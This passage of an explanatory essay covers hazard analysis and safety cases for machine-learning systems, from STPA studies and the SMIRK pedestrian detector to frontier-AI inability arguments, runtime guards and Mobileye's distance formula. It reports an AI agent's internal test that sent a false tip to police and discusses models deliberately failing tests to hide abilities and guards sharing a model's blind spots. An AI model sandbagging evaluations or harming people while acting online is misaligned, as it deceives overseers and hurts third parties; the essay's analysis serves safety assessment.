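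Anthropic responded by changing its training and switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that access will stay off until the company is confident that it can control its agents, and that Anthropic admits alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer. That admission is a good reason to prefer cutting off access over changing the training as a first measure. Cutting off access removes the first three hazards in internal tests but makes the fourth worse, because customers' agents will still encounter real websites. A realistic imitation of the web would reduce that problem but would be expensive.

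We don't know whether a team in June 2026 would have produced the row about forms, and the illustration isn't evidence that it would have, because all this is easy to write in hindsight.

### What happened when researchers tried it

Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies to learn how people who already handle the social and ethical risks of machine learning would react to FMEA and STPA. The group included 11 researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two software engineers. Most interviews lasted an hour. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then ten minutes discussing each. The interviewer alternated the order between interviews so that neither method always had the advantage of coming first.

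The interviewees described their existing work as improvised and had no agreed definition of a social or ethical risk. One product manager said that sociologists think in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure, which is close to the difference between STPA and FMEA. People at four of the six companies reported formal ethics reviews, but teams could skip the optional ones. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products, and an ethics analyst said of the job that "it's not revenue generating work". Sometimes nobody knew whether the research team or the product managers were responsible for checking a dataset. After a launch, companies had no rigorous way of finding these risks and depended on users, journalists and outside auditors to report them.

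Rismani and colleagues conclude that both methods could give this work an appropriate structure, but that the industry's pace would make them hard to adopt. The evidence for the first conclusion is thin, because none of the interviewees had expertise in safety engineering or carried out an analysis. They gave first impressions of a method they had known for a quarter of an hour. The second conclusion is more convincing because it draws on their knowledge of their own workplaces. It also agrees with a smaller study by Martelaro and colleagues, who interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. They likewise blamed weak incentives and the speed of development.

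Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023), in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, went further and performed STPA on facial recognition in criminal justice and on a score that estimates a patient's risk of misusing prescription drugs. Doctors and pharmacists in many American states see this score when they prescribe or dispense certain medicines. By the team's informal count, 27 of 51 jurisdictions (the states plus the District of Columbia) used a machine-learning score of this type. Five of the seven largest pharmacy businesses required their pharmacists to use one.

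Five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert worked on the drug score, and five people worked on facial recognition. They had no direct access to the drug-scoring system, the police version of the recognition system, or the data behind either, so they pieced the designs together from manuals, patents, legal documents and similar material. They also changed the fourth question from whether a command stops too soon or lasts too long to whether a controller gives it to an excessive or insufficient degree. The new question suits a score better than a brake, because a doctor can give a score too much or too little weight.

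States adopted drug scores to reduce addiction and overdose deaths, but the scores targeted diversion, which means the illegal distribution of prescription drugs or their use for purposes the prescriber did not intend. The designers had assumed that less diversion would save lives. After working through the hazards and control loops, Jatho and colleagues concluded that it could instead lead to more deaths. For example, a patient whom a doctor turns away because of a high score might buy something more dangerous on the street. Improving the score's accuracy would not reveal this problem, because even a perfectly accurate score would still predict diversion.

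The mismatch is a real discovery about a system that affects a great many patients, but it is harder to judge how much of the discovery is due to STPA. No second team examined the same documents without the method, and an experienced sociologist might have spotted the mismatch quickly without it. The paper says that the sociologist's involvement helped both analyses, and it acknowledges in a footnote that the results depend on the participating experts much more than in a conventional safety analysis.

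Three further studies covered other kinds of system. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani et al., 2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to text-to-image models at three stages: preparing the data, combining the model with other models in a product, and using the product. Both methods revealed functional problems as well as social and ethical ones, which neither method was designed to find. Many of the problems lay in the interactions between models, users and development teams, so the analysts could find them without knowing much about how the image model worked internally.

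*From Silos to Systems* (2024), also led by Rismani, tested whether learned systems are too unusual for STPA. It covered a linear regression, a reinforcement-learning system (one that learns by trial and reward) and a generative model. The main concepts and steps carried over with a few adaptations, which became a guideline called PHASE. Among other things, PHASE aims to trace each harm to a person who can act on it. This addresses the complaint about unclear responsibility from the earlier interviews, if that person also has the authority to delay a launch.

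In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues at OpenAI studied Codex, an early model that wrote computer code. They used their framework to identify technical, social, political and economic hazards, and tied these to an evaluation of what the model can do. The evaluation varies the complexity of the instructions and compares the model's ability to understand and carry them out with a human's. This fills a gap in STPA. Analysts can use STPA to work out what happens if a controller gives an unsafe command, but not to determine whether a new model is capable of giving it. The hazards of a general-purpose model can change with each jump in capability, so the list of hazards needs revising whenever the model is revised.

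### Language models as analysts

Even a modest control structure takes a lot of work to analyse. Ten controllers with five commands each have 50 commands in total, which means 200 questions at four per command. If each answer also depends on three yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the site is live, whether its owner has agreed and whether a person has approved the action, there are eight combinations of conditions and 1,600 questions. This reasoning is repetitive and done in plain language, so it is an obvious task for a language model.

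Early experiments with ChatGPT gave mixed but encouraging results. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), Diemert and Weber had a human analyst question it about three increasingly complex versions of a simple system, and judged the answers useful enough to support the analyst. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), by Qi, Zhao and colleagues, used ChatGPT for STPA on an automatic emergency brake and on a system that manages electricity demand. It found ChatGPT too unreliable without human intervention, but reported that a carefully designed collaboration could outperform human experts. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these studies are a poor guide to current models' error rates.

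In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied STPA to a scenario from a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent and found causal factors that unstructured approaches might miss. Mylius also argues that a systematic method lets language models do more of the work, leaving less for human experts.

Somebody then has to check the model's analysis, however capable the model is. A reviewer can judge whether a row of the table makes sense, but a missing row is much harder to notice, especially at the end of a fluent document with 1,600 entries. Like Rafaela Vasquez in the Uber car, the reviewer is watching a system that is nearly always right. When a company uses a model to analyse an agent built on the same model, both may also have the same blind spots. If the agent does not treat a police form as a serious matter, the analysis may not flag it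 either.

Tests on past accidents may overstate the tool's ability, since the model's training data could include the accident reports. A fairer test would use systems whose problems are not yet public and have a separate human team analyse the same documents. Companies have many unpublished near misses that would be suitable.

### The case for and against relying on these methods

Most of this research is qualitative. It shows that people can apply STPA and FMEA to learned systems and find plausible problems, but not that products analysed this way cause less harm. The research community is also small. Jatho and Joshua Kroll co-wrote both the interview study and *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, and Rismani led three of the studies. People who have invested years in a method may use it better than an ordinary product team would, and judge the results more leniently.

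No one can prove that an analysis is complete, because the four questions can cover only the commands in the diagram. If the analysts of the internet agent had left out the website owner, they would have missed how the spam filter hid the incident. The diagram depends on who draws it, and Rismani's interviewees named this among their main difficulties. They worried about applying an American perspective to products sold around the world, and said that finding the right outsiders and bringing them up to date took time that their companies were reluctant to give.

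Leveson and Thomas answer much of this in their handbook. They report that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every causal scenario the others found and many more, often involving software or accidents without a component failure. Some of the comparisons were blind tests on systems that had had a real accident unknown to the analysts, and only STPA found its cause. They also say STPA took less time and money. These comparisons, particularly the blind tests, are the right kind of evidence, but they come from the method's own developers and mostly concern aircraft, spacecraft and other conventional equipment.

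An outside comparison was less favourable to STPA. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2019), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied both methods to a car's forward collision avoidance system. They found almost all the same types of hazard with each method, with roughly equal effort. STPA did better on software errors and FMEA on component failures, which suggests using both where a company can afford it. The study covered only one system, though, and does not settle how the methods compare on an agent with a browser.

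Defenders of STPA can fairly reply that no method meets the standard of completeness its critics apply. In most companies, the realistic alternative is the brainstorming that Rismani's interviewees described, which doesn't guarantee completeness either and leaves less of a record. Jatho and colleagues stress that each unsafe command in their tables can be traced to a hazard and a loss, so an outsider can see what the team considered and argue with it. They also advise analysts to go into only as much detail as they need to control a hazard, which reduces the work.

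That reply is persuasive for systems that could do serious harm. A team that plans to let an agent submit forms on the live web can spare a few days for a diagram and four questions. The reply is a weaker reason to trust the finished table. A company that treats the table as proof of safety would be worse off than one that knows its safety judgments are guesses.

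## Safety cases for a pedestrian detector and for frontier AI models

A hazard analysis lists events that must not happen, and a safety case is the argument that they will not happen, or will happen rarely enough. It is written for people with reason to doubt the developer, such as regulators. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, define the argument as covering only one use of the system in one environment.

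Both are easy to specify for a braking system that works only on country roads, but much harder for frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI models, because people use them for homework, contracts and computer security.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that someone could dispute, such as "this car will brake for a pedestrian in its path". Evidence includes test results, design documents and inspection records. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, usually by splitting the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. The claim about the car might be split into claims that the radar detects an object, that the camera software classifies it as a person, and that the brakes engage in time.

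All three smaller claims can be true and the main claim still false if the main claim also depends on something else. For example, the brakes might receive a conflicting command from another system. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want safety-case writers to state separately that the smaller claims are sufficient, so that a reviewer can challenge that statement too. Both are computer scientists who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and they now think that many rely too much on trust.

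Their main tool for attacking a case is the "defeater", a doubt that a reviewer or author records against any part of it. The authors must refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay in the document so later reviewers can see which doubts the authors already considered. A critic can also write a counter-case to argue that the system is unsafe.

Many doubts concern the gap between what someone measured and what the case needs. "We tested the software and found no errors" is a measurement, while "the software has no errors" is the useful claim, and getting from one to the other takes a theory of why the tests would have found the errors. A reviewer should also ask whether the evidence would have looked the same if the claim were false. Bayes' rule makes this precise. For a claim *C* and evidence *E*:

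odds of *C* after seeing *E* = odds of *C* before × P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)

If the evidence is equally likely either way, the fraction is 1 and the evidence adds nothing, however many pages it fills.

### SMIRK and the six stages of AMLAS

SMIRK is a research system that brakes for pedestrians, built by a group of Swedish institutes and companies. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, data and a complete safety case for its machine-learning component. The system runs only in a driving simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that calls for 34 documents over six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

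SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a learned detector checks the camera image for a person. A learned anomaly detector then rejects anything too different from the training images. A few hand-written rules provide a last check, for instance that a pedestrian must be on the ground.

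The team identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and braking for something that isn't one ("ghost braking"). They rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can also brake. That assumption failed in Tempe, but it is more reasonable here because SMIRK assists a person who is driving the whole time.

The operational design domain is deliberately very narrow. The vehicle drives at up to 70 km/h on single-lane country roads with clear markings and open green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

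**Requirements.** The team turned the braking rule into numerical requirements, four of which appear in the table below. The detector must also locate a pedestrian to within 50 cm and process at least ten images a second. The 93% figure comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked it in a feasibility analysis and in system tests, but they did not derive it from any agreed limit on injuries.

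In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues take acceptable-risk targets as an input from the wider safety process, and the safety case for the component assumes that its safety requirements are correct. This division of labour is sensible, but it means that the component's case does not examine the requirements themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all modern aircraft failures to mistakes in establishing what the requirements should be, and none to a failure to verify software against them.

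**Data.** The team ran 616 scenarios with each of the simulator's eight human figures, varying speed, direction and distance, for a total of 4,928. It ran another 100 with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, as examples of things that are not people. It trained the detector on three of the figures, two men and a woman, and kept a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker for the final verification, so the detector saw no children in training.

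The pedestrian detector is a standard network with about 7.5 million parameters. The team chose its confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian to keep false detections low. The anomaly detector compresses each picture to about 3% of its size and tries to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the picture is unlike those in the training set. Once the anomaly detector has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter.

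**Verification.** Engineers from a company that had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 new images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

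The largest position error was 12.8 cm. Within 80 metres, the full system found the child in 99.4% of the images, which is good evidence that the detector generalised beyond the three figures it was trained on. It did worse with people only partly in the frame, missing about 22% of them.

**Deployment.** The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians and 13 with other shapes, and repeated the tests with small random changes. They chose the 25 encounters from 2,430 possible combinations of distance, speed, angle and other settings so that every pair of settings occurs at least once. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes.

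The car still hit two of the pedestrians. One started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and hit them at 15.99 metres per second. The other started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before hitting them.

### Attacking the SMIRK case

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the table contradicts this. The written requirement allows at most 1% of five-image sequences to have two or more misses. The team reported its results against a limit of 3%, which the full system met with 2.3%. The discrepancy may be a clerical error, but neither version of SMIRK passes under the written limit. The detector alone has too many false detections, and adding the anomaly detector to remove them causes too many repeated misses.

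Repeated misses matter more than isolated ones, because a car that misses a person in one image can still detect them in the next, a tenth of a second later. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK missed about 2% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses occurred at random, about 0.4% of five-image sequences would contain two or more (10 × 0.02²). The actual share was almost six times as high, so the misses tend to occur in runs.

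The results by type of pedestrian suggest why. Adding the anomaly detector raised the number of missed women from 74 to 87, and the number of missed men from 54 to 2,600. The only man in the verification images was the construction worker. Apparently the anomaly detector often took him for a foreign object, perhaps because of his clothes. All the additional misses were within 50 metres of the car. At close range, the full system had the most trouble with the worker, although Borg and colleagues identify children as the most troublesome group. A car on a country road is quite likely to meet road workers. In the system tests, SMIRK braked for him all four times, so the problem may not appear in every encounter.

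A reviewer would also question how the team scored those tests. The two collisions count as passes because SMIRK only had to start braking to pass. That criterion is defensible when a person appears too close for any car to stop. But in the faster collision the car and the runner took about a second to meet, and hard braking should have reduced the car's speed by much more than 0.01 metres per second.

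Some oddities make SMIRK look better than it is, but the calculation of "pedestrians found" makes it look worse. It divides by all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only about 96.3%.

The simulator limits all of this evidence because its roads contain only what the team put there. The detector learned to distinguish people from cylinders and empty fields, but not from scarecrows, signposts or deer. Every pedestrian also has the same radar signature. Borg and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also report that the industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what. A regulator would want that record, since a safety case depends partly on who is willing to sign it.

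The case supports the modest claim that the detector recognises most simulated people on an empty simulated road. Outsiders could find the errors only because the team stated its requirements explicitly, as AMLAS requires, and published everything, so it would be unfair to treat the errors as proof that the method failed. But the case is long for such a small domain, and the team still missed a conflict between two of its own numbers.

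### Arguing that a model is unable to do harm

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the American aviation regulator certifies whole aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software by itself, because the hazards arise in the software's surroundings. A safety case for a pedestrian detector can specify those surroundings, such as an empty country road, but the developer of a general-purpose language model doesn't know whether a customer will use it in a hospital, a bank or a chemical plant.

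One way around this is to argue that the model cannot cause serious harm in any setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches such an "inability argument", whose main claim is that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The argument breaks this claim down into "red lines", dangerous capabilities that the model must not have, and cites tests as evidence that the model has not crossed them. The paper explicitly does not claim that such a case would be sufficient, even for near-term systems.

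*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates the steps of a safety case using cyberattacks. The developer describes ways a model could cause harm, for example by helping a novice break into a company's network. It then picks test tasks that stand in for the difficult parts of each attack, decides which tools and how much help to give the model, and runs the tests. If the model fails tasks that are easier than the real attack, the developer argues that it would fail at the attack too.

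A reviewer can challenge each of these steps. The developer may have overlooked a way of causing harm, or the tasks may be harder than the attack in a way nobody noticed. Although one success proves that a model can do a task, a failure does not prove that it cannot. The model might succeed with more time, and users may later find better instructions or connect it to better software.

Bayes' rule shows how much the evidence from a failed test depends on the testers' effort. Suppose a model without the dangerous ability fails a test 99% of the time, and a model with the ability fails it 50% of the time because the testers gave it poor instructions. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks the ability by 0.99 / 0.5, or about two. If the testers work harder, so that a capable model would fail only 5% of the time, a failure multiplies those odds by about 20.

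The calculation changes again if a model might fail on purpose. A model that recognises a test and hides an ability could produce exactly the same results as one that lacks it, which moves the fraction back towards 1. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), from a British doctoral centre for safe AI, takes up a related problem in a case study that combines deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while that serves hidden aims, with capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper reworks earlier sketches of safety cases using methods from established safety-critical industries. Those methods can organise the doubt about deception, but more behavioural tests of the same kind would do little to remove it.

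Even a sound inability argument covers only one model with the tools available at the time, and it fails once a model gains the ability in question. The developer then has to argue either that the model will not use the ability or that something will stop it.

### Why testing is not enough

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that no feasible amount of testing would justify the confidence that critical systems need. An airliner's most critical functions must fail no more than about once in a billion hours, and showing this by testing alone would take about 115,000 years.

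Aviation engineers overcome this problem by studying how a system works. If they understand its design and have checked that the software follows it, they can be fairly confident that it contains no serious faults, so they need less evidence from testing. Under the model that Bloomfield and Rushby use, if engineers are 95% confident that there are no faults, a run without failures can support confidence in about ten times as many further hours of failure-free operation. Without that prior confidence, the same run supports only even odds of operating for an equal period without failure. Regulators can also begin by requiring enough assurance for a small fleet's first year, rather than for a lifetime, and then use each year without failures as evidence for the next.

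Bloomfield and Rushby consider the necessary understanding infeasible for machine learning at present. Developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment, and nobody can explain from its parameters what it will do in every situation. Mathematical proof can replace some of this understanding, but so far only for narrow properties. A developer with neither has to rely on testing that gives low confidence, such as red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour.

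Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many uses of AI need far less assurance than an airliner does. They suggest rough levels of one failure in a thousand for weak assurance and one in a million for modest assurance. They also warn that small risks can become intolerable on a vast scale. A model that handles a billion requests a day and fails seriously on one in a million would have 1,000 serious failures daily. Their most demanding figure, one in a trillion for threats to humanity's existence, is explicitly speculative, and it's hard to see how anyone could gather evidence for it.

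### What surrounding safeguards can contribute

If nobody can justify high confidence in a model, the safety case can rely on another component of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend simple "guards" that check the model's actions while it runs and block the dangerous ones. For example, a nuclear plant's protection system can shut down the reactor by monitoring a few temperatures, pressures and flows, without a detailed picture of the core. The developer must show that the guard works, but this is much easier than showing that a large network does.

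This is a good answer where the guard can be simple. Software can stop an AI agent from submitting any web form without interpreting the form. But a guard against help with biological weapons has to distinguish a dangerous question from a student's harmless one, which takes another learned model with its own errors. SMIRK's anomaly detector was a learned guard of this type, and it stopped the system from detecting the construction worker.

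Adding guards helps only if they fail on different occasions. If a model and its guard each fail independently once in a thousand cases, they will fail together once in a million. If the same unusual wording defeats both, they will still fail together once in a thousand. Bloomfield and Rushby say that using different designs probably makes a system safer, but that it is very difficult to prove by how much.

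They also suggest checking a learned component's output against general knowledge. In their example, a car's detector wrongly classifies a picture on the back of a lorry as a bicycle, and a second program overrides the result because the car is on a motorway, where bicycles are not allowed. But people sometimes ride bicycles where they shouldn't, and Uber's software was built on a similar assumption, that pedestrians would not be outside crosswalks. The second program would therefore need its own safety case.

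In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby complained that none of the company or government frameworks they had examined mentioned safeguards separate from the model. The frameworks relied on adjusting the model itself, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. Their criticism is now partly out of date, since Anthropic and other developers use separate classifiers to screen some conversations. Whether these classifiers are good enough depends on the non-technical question of how many failures are acceptable.

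### Who sets the threshold

A safety case has to show that a system is safe enough. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object that AI developers have decided for themselves what "enough" means. They distinguish risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will withstand, from a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act. In their account, elected representatives, regulators and experts should settle the tolerance, the threshold should follow from it, and a developer can write a safety case to show that its system stays below the threshold only after both are set.

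They follow the example of Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who developed early methods of risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks people accept in ordinary life. He thought that in a democracy the technologist's job was only to measure the risk, and others should decide whether to accept it.

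By that standard, Khlaaf and Myers West find the companies' frameworks confused. They criticise Google DeepMind for using safety cases to produce targets, when a safety case should test whether a system meets a target set elsewhere. They also object to claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" when nobody has defined or quantified the term. Industrial standards, by contrast, give numerical ranges for failure rates. At the highest of four levels, a safety function may fail between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of the times it is needed.

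They write mainly about military uses, where they also reject average human performance as a threshold because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do. AMLAS, by Hawkins and colleagues, is more permissive. It lists comparison with an existing system as one source of acceptance criteria, and its cancer-screening example takes account of what human experts achieve. Such a comparison is useful for screening, where records show how often radiologists miss a tumour, but less so for a model that might help someone build a weapon, because there is no normal rate to compare it with.

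The lack of a comparison is also a problem for Khlaaf and Myers West. Starr could draw on statistics about accidents and disease. Nobody has such statistics for a catastrophe caused by AI, so a legislature that set a limit of one in a million a year could not tell whether a developer had met it. Public bodies could instead specify which capabilities require which safeguards, and who may approve an exception. This would not satisfy the demand for numbers, but it would take the decision away from the people who profit from a release.

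Bloomfield and Rushby, who are more sympathetic to safety cases for frontier models, agree that tolerability is "a social and political issue". They cite Britain, where a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the health and safety regulator to publish how it decides which risks are tolerable. No comparable process has decided what level of risk is tolerable for frontier AI.

### Company frameworks and the EU code in late 2026

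Developers have also written their own rules. An early example was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old version defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic also promised to pause development if its models outpaced those safeguards.

Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost reported that the company also blamed increased competition and a lack of effective regulation. The new policy contains industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, published risk reports with provisions for external review, and an appendix on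 commitments that relate to competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

The argument about competitors is serious, because a pause by the most careful company could leave the others to lead. But it concerns whether to accept a risk and doesn't show that the risk is small. A safety case should separate the estimate of the risk from the decision to accept it, so that a reader can agree with the estimate and still reject the decision. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic has essentially replaced hard commitments with arguments it finds reasonable. Anthropic also set the old levels itself, so they were never legitimate thresholds by Khlaaf and Myers West's standard. Still, they had the advantage that Anthropic had to state them before it knew what a particular model could do and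 how much money it might earn.

Mowshowitz also reports Anthropic's finding that the old policy did not create agreement about how much risk particular models pose, and notes that the level of risk is especially unclear in biology. Red lines work well while a model is clearly below them, but become hard to apply when test results are ambiguous, which is when a decision matters most.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, puts some outside pressure on these decisions. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must say in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable. They must use measurable tiers based at least partly on capabilities, and allow a safety margin. They may go ahead with development or release only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise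 they must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

Anthropic signed the code, so it is still committed not to proceed in some circumstances, whatever its own policy says. But under the code, each company defines its own tiers and justifies them to the regulator. The code addresses the complaint that developers can improvise their thresholds after the fact, but not that the public has never agreed to them.

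By November 2026, some of the doubts came from inside the companies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report for Axios that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Anonymous accounts cannot replace test results, and outside readers cannot check such accounts. But the employees may have seen the evidence, and a reviewer would record their doubts as defeaters that the companies have to answer.

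The report also makes it harder to accept Khlaaf and Myers West's view that dangerous capabilities are largely speculative. But it strengthens their objection about thresholds, because a company that can no longer argue that its model lacks such capabilities has to decide how much risk to accept.

Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The false tip to the Philadelphia police supports Anthropic's point because it came from an internal test, so a model that can reach the internet needs a safety case even if it is never sold.

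## Self-driving cars: safety as a distance formula and as a crash rate

Engineers working on self-driving cars have tried to put a number on "safe enough", which nobody has managed for frontier models. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems that Intel bought in 2017, calculates how much distance a car must keep to avoid causing a crash. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its cars' crash rate and compares it with that of human drivers. Mobileye's engineers can prove that a distance is sufficient before a car goes on the road, but the proof depends on assumptions about how other cars behave. Waymo can measure its crash rate without those assumptions, but only after its cars have been driving on the road.

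### A minimum following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out Mobileye's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They aim for a car that never causes an accident, and base this on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They don't claim that the car will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop its neighbours from swerving into it, and a rule against being surrounded would keep it parked.

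RSS turns that duty into five rules. A car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way when another driver has not given it. It must be careful where visibility is limited, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

The rule about hitting someone from behind has the simplest mathematics. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is accelerating. The rear car keeps accelerating until it reacts, and then brakes less sharply than the front car. The minimum safe distance between them is

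d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ: the rear car's response time
- a: the most the rear car will accelerate during that time
- b_min: the least braking the rear car will then apply
- b_max: the hardest braking to expect from the front car

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

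Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a b_max of 8 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more, it needs a gap of 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. That is two seconds of travel, a common rule of thumb for human drivers. If it brakes at 6 m/s² or more, the third term falls to 36.75 and the gap to 22 metres.

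The proof works by induction. When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must make a "proper response". Within the response time, it must start braking at b_min or harder, and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula ensures that no collision happens during this response. The car is then back in a safe state, and the same argument applies each time the gap becomes too short. The car can also do the calculation separately for each neighbouring car and obey the strictest result, which saves a great deal of computing.

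*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems, and translated the verified model into Python while preserving the proof. There is little reason to doubt the mathematics, at least for cars following each other in a lane.

### Which braking is reasonable?

The same proof supports both the 40-metre gap and the 22-metre gap, and it does not determine which one a car should keep. The value of b_max is particularly hard to choose because the rear car cannot examine the front car's brakes. If the front car brakes harder than b_max, the proof no longer applies and the cars may crash. A very high b_max avoids this but makes the rear car leave an excessively long gap. With no limit on the front car's braking, the last term disappears and the rear car in the example has to leave 65 metres, as if the car ahead could stop instantly.

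Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, calls the model's distinction between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally social" because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

IEEE 2846, a technical standard published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that developers must consider in common situations, such as how hard a car ahead might brake. The assumptions must cover reasonably foreseeable behaviour, but the standard does not set their numerical values. Two companies could therefore both comply while one keeps its cars 22 metres behind the car ahead and the other keeps 40.

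Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, raises a different problem, which is that even if a legislature chose the values, roads and vehicles wouldn't match them. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a study funded by Intel, lists factors that change how well a car brakes, including worn tyres, overheated brakes, puddles, slopes and bends. On a bend, a tyre that is turning the car has less grip left for stopping it. The front car may have better tyres than its manufacturer fitted. Two cars can also brake differently on the same stretch of road, for instance if the front car's wheels are on a cleared track through snow and the rear car's are on ice beside it.

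For two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, the calculated safe distance ranges from 1.4 metres, when the rear car has much better grip, to 727 metres, when the rear car is on ice and the front car is on a good surface. Passengers would be unlikely to accept a car that kept 727 metres on a dry road, but a car that kept a normal dry-road distance of about 40 metres could not stop in time on ice.

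They also found that the formula can give too short a gap when the rear car brakes harder than the front one. The formula compares where the two cars come to rest, and its proof assumes that the front car brakes harder. Suppose the front car in the earlier example has poor brakes (3 m/s²) and the rear car has good ones (8 m/s²). The formula gives a minimum gap of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of the front car's resting place. But the rear car gains about 0.6 metres on the front car while reacting, and as much again before braking brings it down to the same speed. It therefore needs a gap of 1.25 metres to avoid hitting the front car before it stops. Koopman and colleagues added a correction for such cases.

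To handle this variability, Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, such as a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph. Engineers prove a safe distance for each region, and the car estimates which region it is in. This makes the car much more useful, because it has to keep enormous distances only in the rare places that need them. But the guarantee now depends on the car recognising ice, which it will sometimes fail to do. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this may look like "just shuffling uncertainty around", but reply that it separates what engineers can prove from what they can only estimate. The separation helps anyone who has to review the system, but it does not improve the car's ability to detect ice.

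The car must also detect the vehicle in front of it. Mobileye uses at least two independent sensing systems to detect every object. If each misses something dangerous about once in 30,000 hours, both will miss it at the same moment about once in a billion hours. Engineers can check each system's rate with a manageable amount of recorded driving. As with the guards in a safety case, multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the systems fail independently, and heavy snow could make both fail at once.

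### Varshney's definition

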